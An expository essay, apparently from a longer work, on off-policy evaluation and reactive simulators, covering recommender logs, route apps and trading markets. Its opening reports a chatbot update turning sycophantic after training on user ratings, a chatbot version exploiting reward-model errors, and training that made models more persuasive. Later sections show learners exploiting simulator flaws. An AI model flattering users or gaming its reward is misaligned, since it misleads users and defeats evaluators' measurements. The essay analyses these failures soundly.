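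A version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become fawning. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly off, but the company launched it because of good results in live tests. OpenAI later withdrew the update. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

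This is good evidence that live tests can favour flattery, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and its early assessment was that the combined changes may have caused the problem.

Nie and colleagues later found several reasons not to use such ratings directly in online reinforcement learning. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so models trained to predict ratings preferred long answers over clarifying questions. Ratings also tended to come at the end of a conversation, when people were saying thank you and good night, which rewarded flattery. The team decided to use predicted user reactions only to help select training examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more broadly that training on human feedback may reward manipulation,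 and cites studies in which training models on whether they convinced users made them more persuasive.

The clearest failure at Meta was version 12. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, usage fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and it now tries to keep the preference rate from the user-trained model below 65%. The problem showed up in the live test because usage fell, so a chatbot that raised usage by making lonely people more dependent on it could have passed.

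## How far can reweighting or caution correct what the log leaves out?

Meta's team learned that version 12 of its chatbot was worse by testing it on real users. With off-policy evaluation, engineers try to judge a new policy from a log instead. This works best if the old system made some of its choices at random, because the log then contains a sample of what follows each choice. The new policy would make those choices in different proportions, but an engineer can correct for that by weighting the logged examples.

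Suppose a site shows each visitor one of two items, picked at random, with A four times as likely as B:

| Item | Displays | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| B | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Both | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |

The goal is to estimate the click rate if the site always showed B. The logging policy chose B with probability 0.2, called B's *propensity*, so each display of B stands in for five visitors. Counting each of B's 30 clicks five times and ignoring A's clicks gives 150 clicks per 1,000 visitors, or 15%.

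This method is called *inverse propensity scoring* (IPS). Let x be what the site knows about a visitor, a the item it showed, and r the reward (here 1 for a click and 0 otherwise). Write π₀(a|x) for the propensity and π(a|x) for the probability that the target policy would choose the same item. In the form given by Jeunen (2025), in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, the estimate from n rows is

V_IPS = (1/n) Σ [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] · r.

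The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that over many logs collected in the same way it would average out to the target policy's true value. To see why, take one visitor x, and let r̄(x, a) be the average reward from showing them item a. The logging policy shows a with probability π₀(a|x), so the expected weighted reward is

Σₐ π₀(a|x) · [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] · r̄(x, a) = Σₐ π(a|x) · r̄(x, a).

The propensities cancel, which leaves exactly what the target policy would earn from this visitor. Averaging over visitors completes the proof.

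This proof uses the no-influence assumption twice, because both the reward r̄(x, a) and the mix of visitors have to be the same under both policies. Suppose people tire of B when they see it daily, and then click on it only 8% of the time. In the log, they saw B on about one visit in five, and 15% is the right click rate for one more display to someone with that history. But a site that always showed B would get 8%, less than the 11% it started with, and a larger log wouldn't correct the estimate.

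### Adding a model of the reward

An engineer can also train a model, r̂(x, a), to predict the reward for any item, and average its predictions for the items the target policy would choose. This *direct method* gives steadier estimates than IPS, but they are wrong wherever the model is wrong. The *doubly robust* estimator starts with the model's predictions and uses weights to correct them:

V_DR = (1/n) Σ { Σₐ π(a|x) · r̂(x, a) + [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] · (r − r̂(x, a)) },

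where the a in the second term is the item in the log.

Suppose the model predicts that B gets clicks 12% of the time. That works out to 24 clicks from the 200 displays of B, which is six too few. Counting those six missing clicks five times each adds 30 clicks per 1,000 visitors, or 3 percentage points, and raises the estimate to 15%.

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that the estimate is accurate when either the reward model or the model of the past policy is good. If the propensities are right, the weighted errors cancel the reward model's mistakes on average, and if the reward model is right, its errors average zero, so wrong weights do no harm. If both are off, the estimate can be wrong. For example, an engineer who believed B's propensity was 0.25 would use a weight of 4 and, with the 12% model, get 14.4%.

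The doubly robust estimate usually varies less than the IPS estimate because its weights multiply only the model's errors rather than the whole reward. But neither the model nor the weighted errors include data on people who see B every day, so the estimate would still be 15% even if those people tired of it.

### When the weights fail

IPS needs *overlap*, which means the logging policy must sometimes have taken every action that the target policy might take. Many systems don't meet this condition. An ad auction usually shows whichever ad has the highest score, so every other ad has a propensity of zero. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) points out that every weight is then 1 if the new policy agrees with the old one and 0 if it doesn't. The new policy gets no credit for any display it would change, so its estimate can never exceed the old policy's result. If the old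 ads got clicks 10% of the time, and a new policy kept 70% of them with the same average click rate, its estimate would be 7% however good its other choices were.

Yeom and colleagues work around this by treating the competition as random. They use the log to estimate how likely an ad with a given score is to beat its rivals, and derive an approximate propensity from that. In a two-week live test at the Korean internet company NAVER, the method was right 92% of the time about whether the click rate would rise or fall. But it takes the rivals' scores from the log, so it would miss a change in how advertisers bid.

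Weak overlap also causes trouble. When a rare action has a large weight, a few rows can determine the whole estimate. A common check is the *effective sample size*,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where w is the weight on each row. For the policy that always shows B, it is 200 out of 1,000. For one that shows each item half the time, it is 640, because that policy is closer to the log.

Engineers often make the estimate less variable by *clipping*, or capping the weights, but this also biases it. With a cap of 3, the estimate for always showing B falls from 15% to 9%, while the estimate for always showing A stays at 10%, so A now looks better even though it is worse.

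A cap that is too loose can also hurt performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists live experiments that Chen and colleagues reported in 2019, in which YouTube used such weights to train a recommender. Raising the cap from about 20 to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52%.

The most dangerous failure doesn't show up in the weights at all. Suppose the site's editors, rather than a random number generator, chose the items, and they tended to show B to keen readers. Keen readers click on either item 20% of the time and everyone else never clicks, but the log doesn't record who is keen:

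| | Keen readers | Others | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw A | 400 | 400 | 80 |
| Saw B | 150 | 50 | 30 |

The totals are the same as before, so IPS still gives 15% for B. But showing B to everyone would get 110 clicks from the 550 keen readers, or 11%, the same as showing everyone A. Keenness is an *unrecorded confounder*, a cause of both the action and the outcome that is missing from the log. If the log had recorded it, the engineer would have used the keen readers' own propensity, 150/550, which gives a weight of about 3.67. Multiplying their 30 clicks by that weight gives 110, the correct total.

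*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) extends off-policy learning to logs that may have such hidden causes. The method uses a diagram of what affects what, which has to come from knowledge outside the log.

Random choice rules out this problem. For a small share of its traffic, Netflix picks promotional images and video previews at random and records the probabilities it used. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, call this the most important ingredient in getting offline results that track live ones.

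### Ten days of the same item

IPS can, in principle, measure how people tire of B. By chance, some users in the log saw B several days in a row. The engineer can treat each user's whole sequence of displays as one action, and multiply the daily weights:

w = [π(a₁)/π₀(a₁)] × [π(a₂)/π₀(a₂)] × … × [π(a_T)/π₀(a_T)],

where each probability may depend on everything that happened earlier in the sequence. The proof works as before, and the reward may now depend on the whole history.

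Enough such users are hard to find. A user who sees B ten days in a row gets a weight of 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, because only one user in 9.8 million would see that sequence by chance. Among 100,000 users, about 800 would see B on all of the first three days and 32 on the first five, but probably nobody would see it on all ten. With 10 million users, the estimate for day ten would depend on whether one or two people happened to click. So reweighting can recover influence on the same user in principle, but rarely in practice without further assumptions.

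If only the last three displays affect a click, the weight is 125 instead of 9.8 million. A more even logging policy would also reduce the weight. If the site had chosen A and B equally often, the weight for ten days would be 1,024.

Instead of multiplying weights, reinforcement-learning researchers often learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the target policy. But the state has to include how often the user has recently seen B, or the function can't represent boredom. The function also has to extrapolate to long runs of B that hardly anyone in the log experienced.

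Other methods assume more about how long-term effects arise. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a recommender that considers the chance that a user will try a show and how much listening tends to follow. In a live test, median listening over 60 days was more than 80% higher than under the existing policy, and the paper calls the model's long-term predictions "almost perfectly calibrated" to the results. The model could predict influence on the same user without a log of every possible sequence of recommendations because it credited later listening to the discovery of a particular show.

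*Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2024) combines old logs with the early results of a live experiment. In a three-week test of three policies on a music service, its method gave the most accurate estimates of third-week streams for all three. The standard weighted estimates had high variance because there were so many items to choose from. Unlike the old logs, the early results included some of the users' response to the new policies.

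### Comparing estimates with live tests

*Beyond IPS* compares several estimators with live results for six ad-ranking policies at Meta, each of which served its own share of traffic. The log had no propensities, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognize which policy a display came from, and calculated the weights from its output. They repeated the comparison on 50 random samples of the data:

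| Method | Average error in click rate | Picked the best of five new policies |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 4.1% | 24% of the time |
| Reward model trained on the plain log | 14.1% | 36% |
| Reward model trained on a reweighted log | 11.6% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, with the plain model | 1.9% | 38% |
| Doubly robust, with the reweighted model | 2.0% | 44% |

Picking at random would be right 20% of the time, so IPS was barely better than chance despite its fairly small errors. The reward models had much larger errors but identified the best policy more often, perhaps because their errors were similar for all the policies. Doubly robust estimates can be within about 2% of the truth on average and still lead to the wrong choice of policy more than half the time.

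This was a hard test, because the best policies were nearly tied. By one reward model's estimates, the top policy was only 0.15% ahead of the runner-up on average, and their order flipped in 24 of the 50 samples. The researchers conclude that a company should compare such close candidates in a live test. In their own simulations, which were easier, IPS picked the best policy in 60% of trials with poor overlap, and the better doubly robust method did so in 90%.

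Netflix's comparisons are also mixed. For video previews, IPS estimated gains over the old model of 0.33% and 0.38% for two new models, and in a live test they increased streaming by 0.187% and 0.193%. The offline and live measures differ, so only the models' ranking can be compared. The live difference between the new models was only 0.006 percentage points, and Kong and colleagues don't report whether it was significant.

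Netflix tried replacing five artwork models, one for each type of display, with a single model. IPS estimates showed gains of 2.2% and 1.7% on two of the five types and little change on the others, but the live test found no significant effect on the company's main measure of discovery. Adding image features to the single model raised the largest estimated gain to 5.7%, and this version produced a significant live gain of 0.127%. The first test shows that a positive offline estimate isn't enough to predict a live improvement. The estimates may still have been right, since gains on two types of display may be too small to affect an overall measure.

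An online biology course provides a more revealing comparison. When students answered a question wrongly, the course gave them a randomly chosen hint, definition or other aid before they tried again. The researchers behind *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) used this log to choose the best aid for each question, and then tested their policy against random choice in over 60,000 live sessions:

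| Measure | Estimated gain | Live gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the second try | 11.3 points | 9.8 points |
| Ten correct answers by the end of the session | 0.7 points | 3.6 points |

The estimate was close for the immediate outcome but about five times too low for the session, probably because it measured the effect of changing one aid while the rest of the session stayed random, whereas the live policy chose every aid. The log has about 3.8 aids per session, so if their effects added up, 0.7 points would become about 2.7. The paper doesn't explain the gap, and the samples also differed. For example, the offline analysis left out sessions with fewer than five questions. Still, the gap is what one would expect if the aids affected the same student repeatedly, and here omitting those repeated effects made the new policy look worse than it was.

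Companies that publish such comparisons may be the ones whose methods worked, so typical accuracy could be lower. Airbnb's engineers use offline evaluation only as a first filter, which takes one or two hours, while a live test takes weeks. In *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) write that offline evaluation lacks accuracy, partly because weighted estimates vary so much and propensities are hard to obtain in a complex system. They add that it can't fully account for how people interact with a list of results.

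### Effects on prices, other people and the next log

Even a perfectly randomized log wouldn't have corrected the route app's error. Suppose the company had sent a random 10% of the 1,500 drivers along Road B every morning. With 150 cars on B, the trip takes 21.5 minutes, compared with 28.5 on A. The propensities are known, there is overlap, and nothing is confounded. IPS gives each driver on B a weight of 10 and estimates that sending everyone to B would result in 21.5-minute trips, but with all 1,500 cars on B the trips would take 35 minutes.

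The estimate fails because each driver's travel time depends on what the other drivers do, and standard estimators assume it doesn't. Statisticians call this dependence *interference*, and it can distort live experiments too. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) writes the reward of unit i as Rᵢ(A₁, …, Aₙ), a function of every unit's actions, whereas IPS treats it as a function of Aᵢ alone.

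An engineer could instead treat a whole morning as one row, so that the row includes the congestion. But if the company assigned each driver independently, the chance of all 1,500 taking B would be 1 in 10¹⁵⁰⁰, so no log would contain such a morning. The number of cars on B would typically vary by about 12 from day to day, which changes the trip by 7 seconds. If the log were precise enough, an engineer could use this variation to estimate how much each extra car slows the road, but predicting the effect of 1,500 cars would also require an assumption about how delay grows at much higher traffic.

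A fund that had chosen its order sizes at random could use its log to estimate its own impact on prices, but not the cost of other funds adopting the same strategy.

An intervention's effects on other people can be recoverable when all of those effects pass through a known rule, such as an admissions algorithm. Munro (2025), in *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, studied whether giving Chilean families information about school quality helped low-income children get into good schools. Schools have limited places, so when more families apply, admission gets harder for everyone. An estimate that ignored this competition put the gain at nearly 1.5 percentage points. Munro reweighted the applications to represent a market in which every family had the information, then ran the admissions algorithm on them. The estimated gain fell to 0.5 points.

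This worked because the rule for allocating places is public, much as the cloud company in an earlier example knew how each request would fill its servers. Roads and stock exchanges have no published formula for how drivers and traders will respond. Munro also had to assume that each family's application depended only on its own information, and that families who reported receiving the information were otherwise comparable to similar families who didn't. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (2025) likewise shows that data from a single policy can be enough to estimate the total effect of a change, given assumptions about the structure of the market.

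Standard estimates also leave out a policy's effect on the next training set. If the site always shows B, its next log will have no displays of A, so the site might never discover that people now prefer A. Showing A to a random 5% of visitors would prevent this. At the click rates in the log, that would lower the overall click rate by only a quarter of a percentage point, but an IPS estimate would include this loss and leave out the value of the information. At YouTube, including a 5% slice of randomized traffic in the training data increased viewing time by 0.07%.

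### Avoiding what the log barely covers

A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated. Suppose the site also has 100 rarely shown items, each with ten displays and a true click rate of 10%. About seven of them will get at least three clicks by luck, giving them an apparent click rate of 30% or more, and the learner would choose one of these instead of B. It would soon discover the mistake if it were learning online, but it gets no new data from a fixed log.

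*Pessimistic* offline reinforcement learning penalizes actions that the log barely covers. Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making*, distinguish two kinds. Some methods keep the policy away from actions outside the data, and others estimate a lower bound on each action's value and choose the action with the highest bound. A simple version of the second kind subtracts 1/√n from the click rate of an item with n displays:

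| Item | Displays | Logged click rate | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 10% | 6.5% |
| B | 200 | 15% | 7.9% |
| Lucky rare item | 10 | 30% | −1.6% |

The learner now chooses B, which is the best choice if people don't tire of it. If they do, the penalty doesn't help, because 200 displays are plenty for estimating the effect of one display. A learner that tracks sequences would do better, because it would penalize long runs of B, which are rare in the log, and probably mix in some A. This would protect the site from the effects of boredom, but the learner would never detect that people get bored.

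Engineers can use the same penalty when they evaluate a policy. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes an estimator for a short-video platform. The estimator lowers the estimated value of any combination of state and action missing from the log, so that it doesn't overrate a new policy.

Staying near the logging policy also limits the damage from a response that nobody has modelled. In the original road example, the replay forecast for sending everyone to B was 15 minutes too low. If the company let a new policy move only 10% of drivers, the forecast would be 29 minutes and the result 27.8, an error of 1.2 minutes. But the forecast would still ignore congestion, and the company would miss the best split. A strictly pessimistic learner would do even worse, leaving everyone on A because the log has no cars on B.

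A small change in the policy can still cause a large response. In the beach example, raising the forecast chance of an accident from 49% to 51% closes the beach.

Cristian and colleagues propose a different kind of caution for decisions that affect outcomes, such as setting a price that changes demand. Their method considers every model in a chosen class that fits the log well, finds the worst result any of them predicts for each decision, and picks the decision whose worst result is best. In the road example, the log fits both a town where the roads clog and one where they never do. Sending 750 cars along each road gives an average trip of 25 minutes in both towns, and any other split is worse in at least one of them. By choosing this split, the company could save drivers 5 minutes without knowing which town it was in.

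But this works only if the engineer includes a model in which the roads clog. If every model in the class has fixed travel times, the worst case is the same as the replay forecast, and the method sends all 1,500 cars to Road B.

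## Can a simulator that reacts restore the missing response?

The log in the road example couldn't show how travel times would change if drivers switched roads, but anyone with the right congestion formula could have calculated it. A *reactive simulator* is a simulated environment that uses such formulas to make the agent's later inputs depend on its actions. An agent trained in one can learn that its orders raise prices or that its advice causes traffic jams. The main difficulty is finding the right response to build into the simulator.

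Engineers have three main ways to build a simulator that reacts to the agent. They can write rules for how other people behave, as in the shopping simulations described earlier. They can run an experiment and fit a causal model to the results. Or they can train a generative model on the log to produce the next event, much as a language model produces the next word, and let it continue from whatever the agent does.

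### Estimating the capacity behind a download speed

CausalSim, a video streaming simulator by Alomar and colleagues, relies on an experiment. They showed that recorded download speeds depend partly on the file sizes the old video player requested, so replaying those speeds gives misleading results when testing a new player. CausalSim first estimates the hidden state of the connection, such as its capacity, then calculates the speed that the new player's choices would have produced on the same connection.

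A simplified version of the method needs only averages. Suppose a service randomly gives half its viewers a player that always requests small files and the other half a player that always requests large ones. Small files arrive at an average of 4 megabits per second and large ones at 5. Assume that speed equals the connection's capacity times a factor that depends only on file size. Random assignment makes the average capacity the same in both groups, so the two factors are in the ratio 4 to 5. A viewer who received small files at 2 megabits per second would have received large ones at 2 × 5/4 = 2.5 megabits per second.

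This could determine whether the video stalls. If the player has 4.5 seconds of video buffered and requests a 10-megabit file, a replay at the recorded speed predicts a 5-second download and a half-second stall. At the corrected speed, the file arrives in 4 seconds, before the buffer runs out.

Without random assignment, the ratio would also reflect differences between the viewers. If the small-file group had connections half as fast, its average would be 2 instead of 4. The method would then multiply speeds by 2.5 instead of 1.25 and overestimate every large-file speed by a factor of two. Comparing small and large files within one ordinary player's log wouldn't work either, because players request larger files when the connection is good. As *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) notes, network conditions affect both the chosen quality and the recorded speed.

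The full version of CausalSim uses three neural networks. The first estimates the hidden conditions from each recorded speed and choice. The second predicts, from that estimate alone, which player made the recording. If it succeeds, the estimate still contains traces of the player's choices, so training adjusts the first network until the second does no better than chance. The third predicts what would happen under the new player. Alomar and colleagues proved that a simpler, linear method can recover the missing speeds exactly if the experiment includes enough sufficiently different players, but the neural version has no such guarantee.

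For each of three players, researchers tested CausalSim by leaving that player out of the data and predicting its stall rate from recordings of the other four. CausalSim's errors ranged from 2% to 28% of the true rate. A standard replay simulator was off by 49% to 68%, and a neural network trained on the recorded speeds was off by 29% to 187%. When the old and new players made similar choices, all three methods predicted buffer levels well, and the neural network was sometimes slightly better.

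The researchers also ran a live test on Puffer, the experimental streaming service that supplied the data. A player called BOLA1 had stalled 82% more than a rival called BBA, and they suspected poor settings. They used CausalSim to test more than 150 versions of the two players in two days, then deployed one retuned version of BOLA1. The replay simulator predicted that this version would stall 1.34 times as often as BBA, which would have led the team to reject it. In the live test, the retuned version was a real improvement: it stalled 0.7 times as often as BBA, close to CausalSim's prediction of about 0.63. This was a single deployment, and the mix of viewers and networks had changed since the original experiment, so the close match may be partly luck.

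CausalSim still assumes that the hidden conditions are exogenous. That is reasonable for one viewer's player, which doesn't change the cable's capacity. Alomar and colleagues say the method can't predict the effect of sending traffic along a different route, because the new route would have different hidden conditions. The method could also fail if everyone on a busy network switched to a player that requested larger files. The viewers would compete for the same capacity, and an experiment that gave each player to only some of them might not reveal how much they would compete.

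### Markets with a hand-written response

Traders rarely have data from a comparable experiment, so they often specify the market's response themselves. One popular design is the *queue-reactive* simulator, in which the rates of new orders, cancellations and trades depend on the current order book. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) fitted such a simulator to one to two years of data on four US shares. For Pfizer, the simulator reproduced the mix of events, the average volatility and most five-minute price changes.

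Then they inserted a large order. Its impact grew in proportion to the volume traded, instead of levelling off as in real markets, and the price didn't fall back afterwards. The simulator's rates depended only on the current book, so the simulator kept no record of the order after it ended.

Noble and colleagues therefore added a memory to the simulator in the form of a running total, φ, that rises with each purchase, falls with each sale, and fades over time. When φ is positive, the simulator multiplies the relative chance of a sale by e^(mφ), which pushes the price back down. They set the strength, m, so that the price impact of a simulated ten-minute order matched a theoretical curve that rises with the square root of time and then partly reverses. Because they tuned the simulator to match this curve, its realistic impact is not evidence that the theory is right. They call their choice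 of curve illustrative and suggest that firms that have data on their own large orders use it instead.

This addition changes which strategies look good. Noble and colleagues simulated a trader with a useful price signal and varied how large a position it could hold. A higher limit always meant more profit when the simulation left out impact, but with impact included, profit levelled off or fell beyond a certain point.

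A single setting can even reverse the response. In the simulator that Espana and colleagues used to train a trading agent, suppose the agent buys every share on sale at the best price. The expected change in price at the next event, in ticks (the smallest price steps), is roughly

½[θ(2 − r) − 1].

θ is the chance that the purchase moves the market's reference price, and r is the chance that the whole book then resets around the new price. With their values of θ = 0.7 and r = 0.85, the price falls by about 0.1 ticks. If r were 0.5, it would rise by 0.025 ticks. The formula covers only the next event, and over longer periods the price fell back at nearly all settings. Still, an agent that trades quickly could learn to trade differently depending on r. The values of θ and r came from the old France Télécom data, and Espana and colleagues trained and tested the agent in the same simulator, so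 their test couldn't show whether the settings were wrong.

Other engineers try to make the simulated market follow the record closely. *EvoMarket* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates Chinese share trading with many artificial traders. Whenever the simulated order book departs from the recorded one, the calibration treats the gap as missing orders and adds them. Calibrating an hour of trading took 12 seconds, and the typical price error was below 0.1 yuan. This method reproduces the past well but would be a bad way to test a new agent, because the correction, if left on, would treat the agent's impact as an error and cancel it. With the correction off, the close fit to the record is little evidence of how the market would react.

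Leclère, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes*, define an order's impact as the price with the order minus the price without it, given the same background events. A log contains only one of these prices. Simulating the other from scratch would add unrelated market noise, so their method keeps as many recorded events as it can. Suppose the model implies that new offers to sell arrive at a rate of 10 a minute in the record, but would arrive at 8 a minute if the agent were trading. Each recorded offer then stays with probability 0.8. If the rate would instead be 12 a minute, every recorded offer stays and the method adds new ones at 2 a minute.

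This calculation is exact if the model is right, but the 8 or the 12 has to come from the model. In this set-up, offers and cancellations react to the agent, but other traders' market orders do not, so the method can't show whether a large purchase prompts other traders to buy.

### Injecting orders into a learned market

A generative model might learn these reactions from the log without anyone writing them down. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five neural networks that generate messages to a stock exchange one after another. The networks had been trained only to predict what comes next, using data on eight US shares from 2022 to 2025. The tests used data on five shares from January 2026.

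The test has three phases:

1. *Free generation.* The model runs without any outside orders, and the researchers compare its output with the real market.
2. *Injection.* They insert 100 small purchases, spaced so that they make up about 10% of market orders. For the chipmaker AMD, each was for about 20 shares, with roughly 400 generated messages in between. They repeat the run with sales and take half the difference in price change, which cancels any drift that would have occurred anyway.
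3. *Relaxation.* They insert ten orders, then stop for ten times as long as the orders took. Real impact typically falls to about half its peak over such a period.

Nigmatulin and colleagues ran each injection again as a *blind control* to separate the mechanical impact of using up offers from the model's reaction. The simulated exchange still filled the injected orders, but the messages and order book given to the model left them out. Any extra impact in the normal run must then come from the model's reaction.

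Plain replay performed perfectly in the first phase because its output was the real record, but it showed no measurable pattern of impact on any share. Order size matters, though. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (Coletta, Jerome and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier test in which an order that made up about 70% of trading did push up the replayed price, but the recorded orders quickly pulled it back once that order ended.

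All five generative models reacted on all five shares, with a peak impact at least three times that of the blind control in all 25 cases and over ten times in 16. So predicting the next message is enough to produce a simulated market that responds to an outsider.

But the response was wrong. According to the square-root law, impact in real markets grows with order size raised to a power of about 0.5, but in the models that power ranged from 0.63 to 1.21. An order four times as large would therefore have 2.4 to 5.4 times the impact in the models, compared with about twice the impact in real markets. On AMD, the impact was also 4 to 17 times too large for the amount traded.

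There was no credible price recovery either. In four of the five models, AMD's price was further from its starting point at the end of the relaxation phase than when the order stopped. It fell back in the fifth, but that model's prices also drifted heavily without any injected orders. An agent trained in such a market would gain nothing by pausing to let the price recover, though pausing is a large part of how real traders reduce their costs.

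Three much simpler simulators came closer on the size of the impact. They replayed the AMD log and shifted prices according to a hand-written rule, and their impact was only two to three times too large. This shows that a sophisticated generator can be a worse place to train an agent than a replay with a rough correction. It isn't evidence that the simpler simulators had learned anything about markets, because people had written the response into them.

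### Why realistic output is not enough

Coletta and colleagues distinguish *realism in isolation*, where the output looks right when nobody else is trading, from *interactive realism*, where it reacts correctly to an outside trader. Most tests of market generators measure the first. A replay can get a perfect score on these tests even though it doesn't respond to trades at all.

The Microsoft results in the new benchmark show how far the two can diverge. The first score below measures the distance between generated and real data, so lower is better:

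| Generative model | Distance from real data | Impact exponent (real markets: about 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba3-4k | 0.134 | 0.86 |
| Mamba3 | 0.163 | 0.81 |
| GDN | 0.178 | 0.79 |
| S5-120M | 0.214 | 0.63 |
| S5-4k | 0.226 | 0.69 |

The models with the most realistic output had the least realistic exponents, though the exponents have error margins of 0.11 to 0.14. Across all the simulators in the study, however, those with more realistic output tended to have more realistic exponents on Google's shares. Realistic output is therefore a poor guide to how a simulator will react.

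Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively attribute the failure to short memory. Most of the models took 500 messages as input at a time, while the 100-order injection on AMD lasted about 40,000 messages. A model can't return the price to its earlier level if its input no longer includes that level. Versions that took 4,000 messages failed in the same way, but 4,000 is still far too few to test the explanation.

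Another possible cause is the self-delusion that affects imitation learners. Suppose that in the log, a run of purchases precedes an average price rise of 2 cents. One cent comes from the purchases and the other from good news that prompted them. A model that predicts the log well will generate a rise of 2 cents after an injected run of purchases, even though no news prompted them. Neither longer memory nor more data of the same kind would fix this. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation, but self-delusion would help explain impact that is too large.

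A simulator can also get the exponent right for the wrong reason. Bodor and Carlier (2025) use neural networks to set order rates in a queue-reactive simulator of German government bond futures, and report in *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* that the simulator reproduces the square-root law. Nigmatulin and colleagues object that earlier tests of this kind, including one by Bodor and Carlier, didn't separate mechanical impact from other traders' reactions.

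The new benchmark has limits too, since it covers only one month on one exchange, one style of order and one rate of trading. The exponent can depend on all of these, so its exact values are less certain than the finding that the models react. That finding seems solid, because the blind control tests it directly and the method found no false pattern in 500 trials on data without any impact.

### An agent tested on twelve old markets

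Even a good reactive simulator proves little if the final test is a replay of recorded data. In *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Zhang and Yu tried to train a trading agent to account for its own effect on prices. They first trained ten imitation agents, each on a different period of the history of QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 share index. They then trained a neural network to combine the agents' trades into a price change that matched historical prices. Finally, they added a reinforcement learner to this artificial market and trained it there.

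Zhang and Yu report that the learner's average return over 12 test periods was 1.98%, compared with 0.97% for a learner trained on historical data. Its average worst loss from a peak was 5.0%, compared with 9.1%. They conclude that training with realistic impact made the learner careful.

But the 12 tests are described as backtests on unseen segments of data, so the prices apparently didn't react to the agent. If so, the tests can show that the agent traded well at recorded prices, but not that it had learned to handle its own impact. An agent that had learned to keep its orders small would score no higher for the impact it avoided.

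The comparison is also weaker than it looks. The learner trained on historical data had almost exactly the same returns as buying and holding the fund, so the new agent mainly had to beat that. The new agent gained 12.2% in rising markets, when the fund gained 18.6%, and lost 6.6% in falling markets, when the fund lost 14.2%. Keeping 55% of the money in the fund and the rest in cash would have gained about 10.3% and lost about 7.8%. The agent did slightly better than that, but most of its protection against losses could have come from holding less of the fund.

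The simulated response has little support as well. The network learned to match prices recorded before the ten imitation agents existed, so the agents had no influence on them. Nothing in its training data showed how much an extra order would move the price. The simulator also has no order book. Zhang and Yu plan to add one and then run several months of paper trading, but prices wouldn't react to the agent there either.

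### Profits that exist only in the simulator

A learner can find a strategy that exploits an error in the simulated response. Coletta and colleagues demonstrated this with a generative model of the order book that had passed a basic impact test. After a large order, the simulated price rose, levelled off and fell back to about two-thirds of the peak, much as in real markets.

They then looked for easy profits. A crude strategy that offered to buy and sell at fixed distances from the best prices made money consistently, although real market makers have to work much harder to make money. Another strategy kept a buy order for 200 shares just below the best price and a sell order for 20 shares. The model relied too heavily on the imbalance between buy and sell orders, so it generated orders that pushed the price up. The strategy accumulated shares as the price rose, then sold them all at a profit.

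A third strategy exploited the way the simulator priced sell orders. The simulator set each new order's price relative to the lowest existing one, so a single small order at a lower price reduced the prices of all the sell orders that followed.

Coletta and colleagues also trained a simple reinforcement learner in this market. Its only inputs were its own holdings and the gap between the best buying and selling prices. It learned a mixture of the first two strategies without being told about the flaws. Giving the generative model more information about the market made these strategies less profitable but didn't eliminate them.

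The model dates from 2022, and newer ones may not have the same flaws. But a learner will still try actions that are rare or absent in the log, where the simulator has the least evidence, and keep those that earn the most reward in simulation. Even without a learner to exploit them, generative models can compound their errors as cloned policies do. *Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data* (2022) warns that a model trained only on real market states may end up simulating exponential market growth.

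The road example shows both the danger and why a rough simulator can still be useful. Suppose the route company knows how Road A clogs but has to guess about Road B, which was always empty in the log. It guesses that B slows by one minute for every 300 cars, when the true figure is one minute for every 100. The simulator still fits the log perfectly, because both formulas give 20 minutes when B is empty. A learner trained in it would send about 938 cars to B. The average trip would then take 22.2 minutes in the simulator but 26.1 minutes on the real roads.

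That is worse than both the forecast and the best possible 24.8 minutes, but much better than the 30 minutes before the app or the 35 that replay led to. Even a response that is wrong by a factor of three can be far more useful than none, as long as nobody trusts the forecast. But if the company had guessed that B never clogs, the simulator would have fitted the log equally well, and the learner would have sent nearly everyone there.

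Engineers can reduce the harm from such errors. Coletta and colleagues would rather have a simulator that makes profits too hard to earn than too easy. They suggest testing it with crude strategies. If those make steady money, the simulator isn't ready to train a learner. They also propose including trading agents while the generative model is still in training, so that it learns to handle an outsider's orders.

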